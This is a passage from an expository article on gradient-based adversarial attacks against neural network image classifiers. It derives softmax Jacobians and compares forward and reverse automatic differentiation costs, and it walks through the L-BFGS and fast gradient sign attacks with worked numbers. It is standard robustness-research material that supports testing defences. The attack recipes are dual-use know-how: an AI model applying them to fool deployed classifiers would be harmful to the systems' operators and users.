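# Gradient-based attacks on neural network classifiers and the role of the Jacobian

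## Classifiers, adversarial examples and input gradients

A gradient-based attack on a neural network classifier changes an input slightly so that the network assigns it a wrong class, often one the attacker chose in advance. The attacker finds the change from derivatives of the network's outputs, which measure how fast each output changes as one number in the input changes. The Jacobian is the matrix of these derivatives. Most of the research concerns images. For example, an attacker might alter the pixels of a vehicle photograph by amounts too small for a person to see, so that the network labels it an ostrich. Researchers have also attacked classifiers of sound, video, text, malware and network traffic.

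### From features to probabilities

A classifier takes an input x made of d numbers, called features, and assigns it to one of K classes. In a greyscale image the features are the pixel intensities, usually scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 features per image and ten classes. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked a network with much larger inputs, Inception v3. It takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels with three values per pixel, so d = 268,203, and sorts them into 1,000 classes.

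The network computes its answer in layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple non-linear function. The most common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The last layer produces K raw scores called logits, z_1(x) to z_K(x), one for each class. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

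p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)) / [exp(z_1(x)) + … + exp(z_K(x))]

The probabilities p_k are all positive and sum to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The softmax also preserves order, so the class with the largest logit has the largest probability. That class is the network's prediction, C(x).

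Training the network requires a single number that measures how badly its probabilities fit the correct label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L(x, y) = −log p_y(x), which is near zero when the network puts almost all its probability on y and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses networks trained with cross-entropy as its baseline.

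### Training and attacking

The partial derivative of a function f with respect to the feature x_i is the rate at which f changes when x_i changes and all the other features stay where they are. If the derivative for some pixel is 3, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises f by about 0.03. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of all d partial derivatives, and it predicts the effect of any small change δ to the whole input:

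f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ

The dot means multiplying each entry of δ by the matching derivative and adding the products. Of all changes with the same small Euclidean length, the one along the gradient raises f the most, and the one in the opposite direction lowers it the most. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train nearly all neural networks, computes all the entries of a gradient together by applying the chain rule backwards from the output through the layers.

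The loss depends on both the weights and the input, and it can be differentiated with respect to either. In training, the designers hold the labelled examples fixed, differentiate the loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower the average loss over many examples. An attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) described earlier attacks this way, as applying the gradients used in training to the input instead of the parameters. The attacker changes x to lower L(x, t) if the goal is a particular class t, or to raise L(x, y) if any wrong answer will do. Both computations run on the same software, so anyone who can train a network can attack a copy of it by changing a few lines of code.

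### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for an input that is very close to a correctly classified one but is assigned a different class. The difference between the two inputs is the perturbation δ. In a targeted attack, the attacker aims for a particular target class t, while in an untargeted attack, any class other than y is enough. With only two classes, the two goals are the same. With more, as Carlini and Wagner point out, an untargeted attack is a way of running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result that takes less computation but is often less accurate.

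Some targets are much easier to reach than others, so a success rate for a targeted attack means little unless we know how the researchers chose t. Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class for each image, and the hardest. The easiest-class rate can mislead when the network is inaccurate. If the network already misclassifies 20% of the images, the attack succeeds on those images without changing them.

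A threat model is a description of what the attacker knows and may do. With white-box access, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can therefore compute exact gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box access more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including the training data, but Papernot and colleagues showed that the architecture and weights are enough to compute the derivatives. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be the class probabilities or just the winning label. Grey-box access covers the cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

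Black-box attackers can estimate gradients from repeated queries. They can also train a substitute network, use its gradients to generate adversarial images, and try those images on the target. Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, and Carlini and Wagner gave this as a reason for assuming white-box access.

Few real attackers seem to work this way, however. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimisation.

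Researchers today run white-box attacks mainly for testing. According to NIST, they analyse these attacks to find out how a system holds up against a worst-case adversary and to evaluate defences. Accuracy on ordinary test images does not measure this robustness. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) tested their new classifiers against three gradient-based attacks. Under one of these, with a perturbation budget of 0.20, their best model kept about 52.9% accuracy on MNIST, while the accuracy of the models without their training constraint collapsed. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) names AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, as the standard one for RobustBench, the reference benchmark in the field. *SDM* (2026) offers a new white-box attack as a more reliable way to evaluate defences.

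An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of a given size proves that the network is not robust to perturbations of that size, but a failed attack does not prove that the network is robust, because the attack may have been too weak.

### Measuring the perturbation

A small change needs a measure of size, and the literature mostly uses three, all of them written as norms of δ:

- L0 counts the features that change. Turning ten black pixels white is a perturbation of size 10.
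- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Turning the same ten pixels white has an L2 size of √10, about 3.2.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature. Brightening every pixel of an image by 0.01 has an L-infinity size of 0.01, however many pixels there are.

The choice of norm matters because norms rank perturbations differently. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel digit by 0.01 gives the maximum L0 size, 784, but an L2 size of only 0.28. Turning ten black pixels white gives a small L0 size but the largest possible L-infinity size. Conventions also vary for colour images, where L0 can count each changed pixel once or count each of its three colour values separately.

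*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an argument for L-infinity that does not depend on human vision. Digital images often store 8 bits per value, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. If every entry of δ is below the precision of the sensor, a classifier should not respond differently to the two inputs. For larger changes, the norms approximate what a person would notice, though Carlini and Wagner concede that none does so perfectly.

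### The attacker's problem

With these definitions, a targeted attack on a given x is an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation, under the chosen norm, that makes the network output t. The condition C(x + δ) = t means that the logit z_t must exceed every other logit at the new point. The last condition, a box constraint, keeps the result a valid image, with every pixel between black and white. An image file also requires each intensity to be a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner solved the continuous problem and rounded the result. When rounding made an attack fail, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time. Rounding erases a perturbation if no entry of δ exceeds about 0.002, half of one grey level. Outside images, validity can be harder to express as a formula. For example,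 an altered piece of malware must still run and do its damage.

Many researchers instead fix a budget ε and look for the perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that most increases the loss L(x + δ, y). This version suits testing defences, because networks can be compared by their remaining accuracy under the same budget. The minimal version measures how far each input is from being misclassified.

For some classifiers the smallest perturbation follows from a formula. Suppose that there are two classes and that both logits are linear in the input, z_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k. The gap z_y − z_t then changes at a constant rate along any straight line, and the L2 distance to the point where the classes tie is

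(z_y(x) − z_t(x)) / ‖w_y − w_t‖₂

as long as that point lies inside the box. Khan and colleagues work with another such family, prototype classifiers, which assign an input to the class of the nearest of a few reference points; there, too, the distance to the boundary between classes has a closed form. But on images these classifiers need a deep network in front of them to reach good accuracy, and the formula then measures distance in that network's output space. An unconstrained network can stretch a tiny change in the pixels into a large change there, so the formula no longer limits what a small change to the image can do.

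The same difficulty arises in any deep classifier. A network built from ReLU layers is linear only within small regions of the input space, and its slopes change whenever a unit switches between zero and a positive value. There are far too many regions to check one by one. The set of inputs that receive class t can have dents, holes and disconnected parts, which makes the problem non-convex. A search that improves δ step by step can therefore reach a perturbation that no small change shortens, even though a much shorter one exists elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner call the class condition "highly non-linear" and too difficult for existing algorithms to handle directly. The condition also provides no direction for the search, since C(x + δ) stays constant until it changes to another class.

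The logits and the loss change gradually with the input, and near x their gradients describe those changes well. Attackers therefore replace the true function with a local linear approximation. They know how to solve the linear problem, and backpropagation gives them its coefficients.

Goodfellow and colleagues went further and argued that near-linear behaviour is the main reason why adversarial examples exist at all. Designers favour components such as the ReLU because nearly linear networks are easier to train. In a linear score with n weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who may change each feature by ε can move the score by as much as ε·m·n, and the changes add up even though each one is invisible. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, this comes to 0.8 for an MNIST digit and 268 for an input the size of Inception's. (Networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights, so in practice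 the growth is slower.)

Carlini and Wagner provide some direct evidence on how far the linear picture holds. For the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they measured the target logit along the straight line from each original image to its adversarial version. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation coefficient above 0.9. However, they found the adversarial images by following gradients, so the result is limited evidence about directions that a gradient-based search would never take.

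### The L-BFGS attack of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimal problem for the L2 norm and replaced it with one that an optimiser could handle. They dropped the all-or-nothing class condition and put the loss on the target class in its place. In Carlini and Wagner's notation, adapted here, the new problem is

minimise c · ‖δ‖₂² + L(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

The constant c sets how heavily distance from x is penalised. If c is large, the solution stays close to x and may keep its old class, while if c is small, the solution reaches class t but moves further than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem with different values of c and keeps the closest image that the network assigns to t. For each value, Szegedy and colleagues ran a box-constrained version of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its gradients at recent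 steps. This procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, but neural networks are not convex, so it finds an approximation.

The approximation was good enough for Szegedy and colleagues to turn correctly classified photographs into images that the network labelled as ostriches. The average distortion was 0.0065, a root-mean-square change of less than two grey levels out of 255.

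Researchers had shown in 2004 that spammers could evade the linear classifiers in spam filters. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to evade several widely used kinds of classifier, independently of Szegedy and colleagues. They worked with two classes, malicious and benign, and altered a malicious sample to make the classifier as confident as they could that it was benign, whereas Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification.

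Szegedy and colleagues had found that adding adversarial examples to the training data could somewhat improve a network. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this was impractical at the time, because generating each example with the L-BFGS attack required solving a computationally intensive constrained optimisation problem.

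## The Jacobian of a softmax classifier and how it is computed

The L-BFGS attack follows the gradient of a single number, but a classifier has K logits and K probabilities, each with its own input gradient. The Jacobian of the logits or of the probabilities collects the K gradients in a matrix with a row for each class and a column for each input feature. It therefore describes how any small change in the input affects the output for every class.

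### One matrix for the logits, another for the probabilities

The Jacobian of the logits, J_z(x), is the K × d matrix whose entry in row k and column i is ∂z_k/∂x_i. Row k is the input gradient ∇z_k, and column i lists the responses of all K logits to feature i. The Jacobian of the probabilities, J_p(x), has the same layout with ∂p_k/∂x_i as its entries. For a small perturbation δ, the first matrix predicts the new logits:

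z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + J_z(x) δ

The product J_z δ is a list of K numbers, each of them the dot product of δ with one row.

A classifier with two features and three classes is small enough to work through by hand. Let its logits be z_1 = 2x_1, z_2 = x_2 and z_3 = −x_1 − x_2, or z = Wx, where W has rows w_1 = (2, 0), w_2 = (0, 1) and w_3 = (−1, −1). At the input x = (1, 0.5), the logits are 2, 0.5 and −1.5, and the softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.798, 0.178 and 0.024. The classifier therefore predicts class 1. Suppose the attacker wants it to predict class 2.

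These logits are linear in the input, so J_z equals W at every x. Its top-left entry is 2, so raising x_1 by 0.1 raises z_1 by 0.2. J_p varies with x because the softmax is nonlinear.

In a deep network both matrices vary. To illustrate this, Papernot and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute the logical AND of two inputs. It has one output, so its Jacobian is a single row of two numbers. The derivatives are small when either input is near 0, and the derivative with respect to the second input has a sharp spike where the output switches from 0 to 1. Between the inputs (1, 0.37) and (1, 0.43), the output climbs from 0.11 to 0.95, an average slope of 14. A Jacobian computed on one side of such a spike is a poor guide to the network's behavior on the other side, so most attacks recompute their derivatives as the input moves.

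### The derivative of the softmax

The probabilities depend on the input only through the logits, so J_p follows from J_z once we know how each probability responds to each logit. The logarithm makes this easy to work out:

log p_k = z_k − log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose that the logit z_j rises. The first term on the right rises at rate 1 if j = k and stays constant otherwise. The logarithm of the sum rises at the rate exp(z_j) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)], which is p_j. The derivative of log p_k is therefore 1 − p_j if j = k, and −p_j if not. Since the derivative of log p_k equals the derivative of p_k divided by p_k, multiplying by p_k gives

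∂p_k/∂z_k = p_k (1 − p_k) and ∂p_k/∂z_j = −p_k p_j for j ≠ k

Raising a logit raises the probability of its own class and lowers the probability of every other class. The derivative of the softmax is the matrix diag(p) − pp^T, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and pp^T has the product p_k p_j in row k and column j.

With two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), applied to the difference between the two logits. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, derives its slope as σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), which matches the diagonal entries above. This slope is largest, at 0.25, when the classes are tied, and it approaches zero as either probability approaches 1. Similarly, with K classes, if one probability is almost 1, every entry of diag(p) − pp^T is almost zero, so J_p nearly vanishes even where J_z is large.

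The chain rule now links the two Jacobians:

J_p = (diag(p) − pp^T) J_z

Written out for the target class t, one row of this equation is

∇p_t = p_t (∇z_t − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k)

The sum is an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the current probabilities. So the target's probability rises in those directions in which its logit rises faster than the average logit does. In the example, the average gradient is 0.798 × (2, 0) + 0.178 × (0, 1) + 0.024 × (−1, −1) ≈ (1.572, 0.154). Subtracting it from ∇z_2 = (0, 1) leaves (−1.572, 0.846), and multiplying by p_2 gives ∇p_2 ≈ (−0.280, 0.151). The other two rows follow in the same way:

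| Class | Logit | Probability | Row of J_z | Row of J_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.798 | (2, 0) | (0.342, −0.123) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.178 | (0, 1) | (−0.280, 0.151) |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.024 | (−1, −1) | (−0.062, −0.028) |

The entry is −0.280, so lowering x_1 by 0.1 should raise p_2 by about 0.028. The true rise is 0.0295 because the slope changes a little as x_1 decreases.

The three rows of J_p add up to the zero vector. This holds for every softmax classifier because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes must cancel. Each row of J_p therefore equals minus the sum of the others, and an attacker who raises the target's probability lowers the total probability of the other classes by the same amount. The rows of J_z need not sum to zero, and in the example they add up to (1, 0).

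Many attacks use the logarithm of the target's probability instead of the probability itself. Its gradient is

∇log p_t = ∇p_t / p_t = ∇z_t − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k

The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only by the factor p_t. Since the cross-entropy loss on the target is L(x, t) = −log p_t, an attacker who takes a step of fixed length gets the same result by raising p_t as by lowering the loss. The gradients' lengths can differ greatly, however. In the example, ∇log p_2 is 5.6 times as long as ∇p_2. Papernot and colleagues show digit images to which their network gave a probability of 0.99 for the correct class and less than 0.000001 for each of the others. For any of those other digits, ∇p_t is less than a millionth as long as ∇log p_t, so rounding errors can begin to matter.

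### Why the directions differ

An attacker who wants class 2 can try to raise its logit, its probability, or its margin over class 1, the current prediction. In the example these goals give three different directions:

- ∇z_2 = (0, 1)
- ∇p_2 ≈ (−0.280, 0.151)
- ∇(z_2 − z_1) = (−2, 1)

The probability gradient lies within 2 degrees of the margin gradient but 62 degrees away from the logit gradient. The reason becomes clear if we rearrange the formula for ∇log p_t. Because the probabilities sum to 1, ∇z_t equals Σ_k p_k ∇z_t, and therefore

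∇log p_t = Σ_{k≠t} p_k (∇z_t − ∇z_k)

Each term is the gradient of the target's margin over one competing class, weighted by that class's probability. In the example, the sum is 0.798 × (−2, 1) + 0.024 × (1, 2). Class 1 has almost all of the competing probability, so its term mostly determines the direction, and class 3 changes it only slightly. If classes 1 and 3 were equally probable, the direction would lie midway between the two margin gradients. With only two classes, there is one competitor, so the probability gradient and the margin gradient point in the same direction.

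The logit gradient contains no information about the competing classes. It points towards higher x_2 and leaves x_1 unchanged, although lowering x_1 would reduce z_1 twice as fast as raising x_2 increases z_2. Moving along (−2, 1), the attacker reaches a tie between classes 1 and 2 at (0.4, 0.8), after a distance of 0.671, which is the shortest possible for a linear classifier. An attacker who follows the logit gradient along (0, 1) doesn't reach a tie until (1, 2), after a distance of 1.5. If the features have to stay between 0 and 1, this attacker has to stop at (1, 1), where the network still predicts class 1.

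A more basic problem with using a single logit is that two classifiers that behave identically can have different logit gradients. Suppose we subtract x_2 from all three logits, so that the rows of W become (2, −1), (0, 0) and (−1, −2). The differences between the logits stay the same for every input, and so do the probabilities, the predictions, J_p and the gradients of all the margins, but ∇z_2 is now zero. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine which of the two versions training will produce.

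### Working through the layers

In the example, the attacker can read J_z directly from the weights. A deep network applies many layers in turn, and its Jacobian is a product of the Jacobians of the layers. For a network of L layers, Margossian (2018), in *A Review of Automatic Differentiation and its Efficient Implementation*, writes this as

J = J_L · J_{L−1} · … · J_1

Each factor is easy to compute. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix A, adds constants and applies the ReLU, its Jacobian is A with zeros in the rows of the units whose output is zero for the given input. The attacker knows the weights and can find which units are active by running the network on that input.

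*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) points out that computing J_z by multiplying these matrices together requires holding every layer's Jacobian in memory and multiplying matrices by matrices. Automatic differentiation, a family of methods, avoids both. These methods break a program into elementary operations with known derivatives and combine those derivatives by the chain rule, so the results are exact up to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. To save work, the software places a vector at one end of the product, so that every step multiplies a matrix by a vector. Automatic differentiation has two modes, one for each end at which the vector can be placed.

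Forward mode starts at the input with a direction u, a list of d numbers. It multiplies u by J_1, the result by J_2, and so on to the output. This gives the Jacobian-vector product J_z u, which contains the rate at which each logit changes as the input moves along u. If u has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, the product is column i of the Jacobian, so one forward-mode pass shows how every logit responds to a single feature.

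Reverse mode starts at the output with a list of K weights v, one for each class. It multiplies v by J_L from the left, and then works back to the first layer. The final result is the vector-Jacobian product

v^T J_z = v_1 ∇z_1 + … + v_K ∇z_K

which is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. If v has a 1 in position t and zeros elsewhere, the result is row t, the full gradient of the target logit. One pass gives the response of a single class to every feature. Backpropagation is reverse mode applied to a neural network, usually starting from the loss.

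The example has two stages, from x to z and from z to p, and their Jacobians are W and diag(p) − pp^T. To get the first column of J_p in forward mode, we start with (1, 0). Multiplying W by this vector gives (2, 0, −1), and multiplying the softmax derivative by that result gives (0.342, −0.280, −0.062). To get the second row in reverse mode, we start with the row vector (0, 1, 0). Multiplying it by the softmax derivative gives (−0.142, 0.146, −0.004), and multiplying that by W gives (−0.280, 0.151). Both modes give −0.280 for the entry shared by the row and the column. Computing all six entries takes two passes in forward mode or three in reverse mode.

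An attacker without access to the weights can approximate a column by finite differences, which means changing one feature slightly, evaluating the network again, and dividing the change in each output by the change in the feature. In the example, raising x_1 by 0.1 gives an estimate of −0.264 for the entry whose true value is −0.2798. Evaluating the network on both sides, at x_1 = 0.9 and x_1 = 1.1, cancels most of the error and gives −0.2796. Smaller steps also reduce the error, until rounding error dominates. The method needs at least one extra evaluation for every feature, so Blondel and Roulet recommend it mainly for black-box functions with few inputs and for checking that a gradient program is correct.

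### The cost of one gradient

A single pass in either mode takes a small multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the network once, however many features the input has. According to Margossian, computing the outputs together with one Jacobian-vector product takes at most 2.5 times as many arithmetic operations as computing the outputs alone. For one vector-Jacobian product, the limit is 4 times. Blondel and Roulet estimate a factor of about two for both modes, assuming each layer's derivative step takes about as much computation as the layer itself. They also cite a 1983 theorem by Baur and Strassen that computing the whole gradient of a polynomial takes at most five times as many additions and multiplications as computing the polynomial.

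Running times are often higher than expected from these counts. In *Gradients without Backpropagation*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022) report that forward mode typically takes 1 to 3 times as long as evaluating the function once, and reverse mode 5 to 10 times as long, though they warn that both factors depend heavily on the program. Reverse mode is slower because the software has to store intermediate results during the forward pass and retrieve them in the opposite order during the backward pass. Even at a factor of 10, reverse mode is much faster than finite differences, which would take 150,529 evaluations to estimate the gradient for a photograph with 150,528 features.

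An attacker's backward pass also takes slightly less computation than a designer's does in training. At each layer, training computes one product that carries the derivatives to the layer below and another that gives the derivatives with respect to the layer's weights. The attacker needs only the first, which at the lowest layer gives the input gradient.

The main drawback of reverse mode is memory. The Jacobian of a layer depends on the layer's input, for example on which units are above zero. Reverse mode uses the layers in the opposite order from evaluation, so the software has to keep this information for every layer until the backward pass reaches it, and memory use grows in proportion to the number of layers. A layer that outputs 64 numbers for every pixel of a 224 × 224 image produces 3.2 million of them, or 12.8 MB in 32-bit format, and a deep network has dozens of layers, though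 many are smaller. Forward mode computes the derivatives during the evaluation and can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, so it needs only about twice the memory of an ordinary evaluation.

Software can reduce the memory of reverse mode with checkpointing, which means storing the results of only some layers and recomputing the rest when the backward pass needs them. Blondel and Roulet work out the trade for a chain of layers of equal size. For 64 layers, their formulas give the following:

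| What the software stores | Layer results in memory | Layer evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer's input | 64 | 63 |
| Only the network's input | 1 | 2,016 |
| Checkpoints chosen by repeated halving | 6 | 192 |

The halving scheme stores the result at the middle of the chain, then processes the second half before the first, applying the same scheme to each half. It cuts memory use to less than a tenth but requires about three times as many layer evaluations.

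Baydin and colleagues proposed a method that avoids the record. They pick a random direction u whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, use forward mode to find the slope of the function along u, and multiply u by that slope. The result equals the true gradient on average. In the three-class example, u = (1, 1) gives a slope of −0.726 for log p_2, so the estimate is (−0.726, −0.726). The direction (1, −1) gives (−2.418, 2.418), and the average of the two estimates is the true gradient, (−1.572, 0.846). Baydin and colleagues trained networks with such estimates, in some cases up to twice as fast as with backpropagation. But a single estimate becomes noisier as the number of features d grows. If the entries of u are +1 and −1, the estimate's mean squared length is d times the squared length of the true gradient. For a photograph with 150,528 features, the estimate is typically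 about 388 times too long and nearly all of it is noise, so an attacker who wants an accurate direction from one image is better off with reverse mode.

### The cost of the full matrix

To obtain the whole Jacobian, the attacker has to repeat the pass once for each column in forward mode or once for each row in reverse mode. Reverse mode needs fewer passes when there are fewer classes than features, and image classifiers have far fewer.

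| Classifier | Backward passes (K) | Forward-mode passes (d) | Size of the matrix, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-class example | 3 | 2 | 24 bytes |
| MNIST digits | 10 | 784 | 31 kB |
| 1,000 classes, 224 × 224 × 3 inputs | 1,000 | 150,528 | 602 MB |
| Inception v3 | 1,000 | 268,203 | 1.07 GB |

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 features. With 1,000 classes, J_z for one such image has 150,528,000 entries, which take up about 602 MB at four bytes each. A single row of J_z takes up about 0.6 MB. An attacker who stores the full Jacobians for 100 images needs about 60 GB.

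Blondel and Roulet explain that reverse-mode software can evaluate the network once, store the results, and reuse them for the backward pass that computes each row of the Jacobian. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as an evaluation, the full Jacobian takes as much as 1,001 evaluations, while one gradient takes as much as two. Forward mode would need about 150 times as much computation as reverse mode for the full matrix. Blondel and Roulet's formulas for a chain of equally wide layers lead to the same ratio of forward-mode to reverse-mode computation, d/K.

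The number of passes is only a rough guide to running time, however. Margossian reports timings for a function from statistical mechanics with a single output. With one input, reverse mode took 1.13 times as long as forward mode because of the overhead of keeping a record. With 50 inputs it took 0.26 times as long, whereas the number of passes would suggest 0.02. Margossian also notes that forward mode can be faster when the numbers of inputs and outputs are similar. In photograph classifiers, d is so much larger than K that reverse mode is still the better choice.

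### The "forward derivative" of 2015

Papernot and colleagues built their attack on what they called the forward derivative, the Jacobian of the function the network has learned. They wrote it with one row for each feature and one column for each class, so it is the transpose of J_p if the outputs are probabilities. In their experiments, they instead differentiated the ten values just before the softmax, which gives the transpose of J_z.

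They computed each entry from the input onwards, starting with the derivatives of the first hidden layer's outputs with respect to a feature x_i. They then computed each later layer's derivatives from those of the previous layer, multiplying by the weights and by the slope of the activation function, until they reached the outputs. This is forward mode with a 1 in position i, and it must be repeated for every feature.

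The Jacobian can be computed by propagating derivatives forwards or backwards, because it is a product of matrices and has the same value whether one multiplies starting from the right or the left. For the digit classifier of Papernot and colleagues, ten backward passes, one from each output, give the same 7,840 numbers as 784 forward-mode passes. Papernot and colleagues wrote that they chose to propagate forwards because they differentiated the network's outputs rather than a loss, and with respect to the input rather than the weights, but neither of these differences from training gradients requires forward propagation.

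Computing the Jacobian one input feature at a time was practical on MNIST. Papernot and colleagues generated each adversarial image in less than a second, and they found that building saliency maps from the finished matrix took the most computation. With 1,000 classes and 150,528 features, this method would need 149,528 more passes per Jacobian than computing it one class at a time. Papernot and colleagues were right that the full matrix holds more information than the gradient of one loss, because it keeps the classes separate, while the loss combines them. The matrix holds the same information whichever way the software computes it.

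### Attacks that need only a weighted sum

Most attackers have no use for all the rows. They want to raise or lower one number that depends on the logits, and by the chain rule the gradient of any such number is a weighted sum of the rows of J_z. The weight on row k is the derivative of that number with respect to z_k. In the three-class example, with class 2 as the target, the weights are as follows:

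| Number to raise | Weights on the three rows of J_z | Resulting gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Logit z_2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Margin z_2 − z_1 | (−1, 1, 0) | (−2, 1) |
| log p_2 | (−0.798, 0.822, −0.024) | (−1.572, 0.846) |
| Probability p_2 | (−0.142, 0.146, −0.004) | (−0.280, 0.151) |

The weights for log p_2 are 1 − p_2 for the target and −p_k for each other class, and the weights for p_2 are the same numbers multiplied by p_2. Both sets are known once the network has produced its probabilities. The attacker runs one backward pass starting from these weights at the output, which computes the weighted sum of the rows without computing each row separately. For the 1,000-class photograph classifier, this produces a 0.6 MB vector without forming the 602 MB matrix.

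One backward pass can compute a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows even when the weights involve all 1,000 classes, as they do for log p_t. An attacker who needs two different sums can get them from two backward passes. For example, two passes are enough for the saliency map of Papernot and colleagues, which combines the target's row with the sum of all the other rows.

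## Stepping along the gradient, once and repeatedly

One backward pass gives the attacker g, the input gradient of the quantity they want to raise, such as log p_t. The best way to turn g into a perturbation depends on the norm that limits the perturbation's size.

### The best step for each norm

Near x, the linear approximation predicts that a perturbation δ raises the number by g · δ = g_1δ_1 + … + g_dδ_d. The attacker wants the largest rise the budget allows.

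Under the L-infinity norm, no feature may change by more than ε. The features do not compete for this budget, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum separately. The term g_iδ_i is largest when δ_i has the same sign as g_i and the full size ε, which gives

δ = ε · sign(g)

The sign function turns positive entries into 1 and negative entries into −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The predicted rise is ε(|g_1| + … + |g_d|).

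The L2 norm limits the length of the whole perturbation, so a large change to one feature leaves less for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · δ is at most ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points the same way as g. The best step is therefore the normalised gradient scaled to length ε, δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, and the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂.

An L0 budget limits how many features change but not how far each one moves, so the box constraint has to limit the distance. A feature with a positive derivative can rise by 1 − x_i, and one with a negative derivative can fall by x_i. The attacker multiplies this available room by |g_i| and changes the features with the largest products. If all features have the same room and only one may change, the best choice is the feature with the largest |g_i|. But the chosen features move a long way, and the linear approximation is least reliable over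 long distances.

In the three-class example, where x = (1, 0.5) and the attacker wants class 2, the gradient ∇p_2 ≈ (−0.280, 0.151) leads to these steps:

| Norm | Direction of the step | Size at which classes 1 and 2 tie |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−1, 1) | 0.5 |
| L2 | (−0.881, 0.474) | 0.671 |
| L0, one feature | (−1, 0) | one feature, lowered by 0.75 |

The sign step moves the input to (1 − ε, 0.5 + ε), where the logits of classes 1 and 2 are 2 − 2ε and 0.5 + ε. They are equal at ε = 0.5, and any larger step reaches class 2. Beyond that point x_2 would exceed 1, but the attacker can clip it to 1 and still succeed, because x_1 keeps falling. The margin z_2 − z_1 starts at −1.5 and has the gradient (−2, 1), so a perturbation of L-infinity size ε can raise it by at most 3ε, which the sign step achieves.

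The logit gradient ∇z_2 is (0, 1), and taking its sign leaves it unchanged, so the step size must still exceed 1.5 to reach class 2, three times as much.

Taking the sign discards the length of the gradient, so even a very small gradient produces a full-sized step, as long as the computer does not round it to zero.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the L-infinity step as an attack, the fast gradient sign method. In its untargeted form, the attacker raises the loss on the correct class:

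x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

In the targeted form, the attacker lowers the loss on the target class instead:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

The second formula gives the same step as using the sign of ∇p_t. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, chose t either at random or as the class with the lowest predicted probability.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the sign step is the most damaging perturbation of its size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. With the same step size, a deeper network for all ten digits had an error rate of 89.4% and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is fair on MNIST because the pixels are nearly all black or white and people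 can still read the digits. A step of only 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a colour photograph.

Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on images produced with the untargeted one-step attack became more accurate on such images than on unaltered ones. Because the perturbation depends on the true label, they concluded that the network had learned to infer the label from the perturbation's pattern. They recommended testing with one-step attacks that do not use the true label.

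### Many small changes, and the limits of the linear argument

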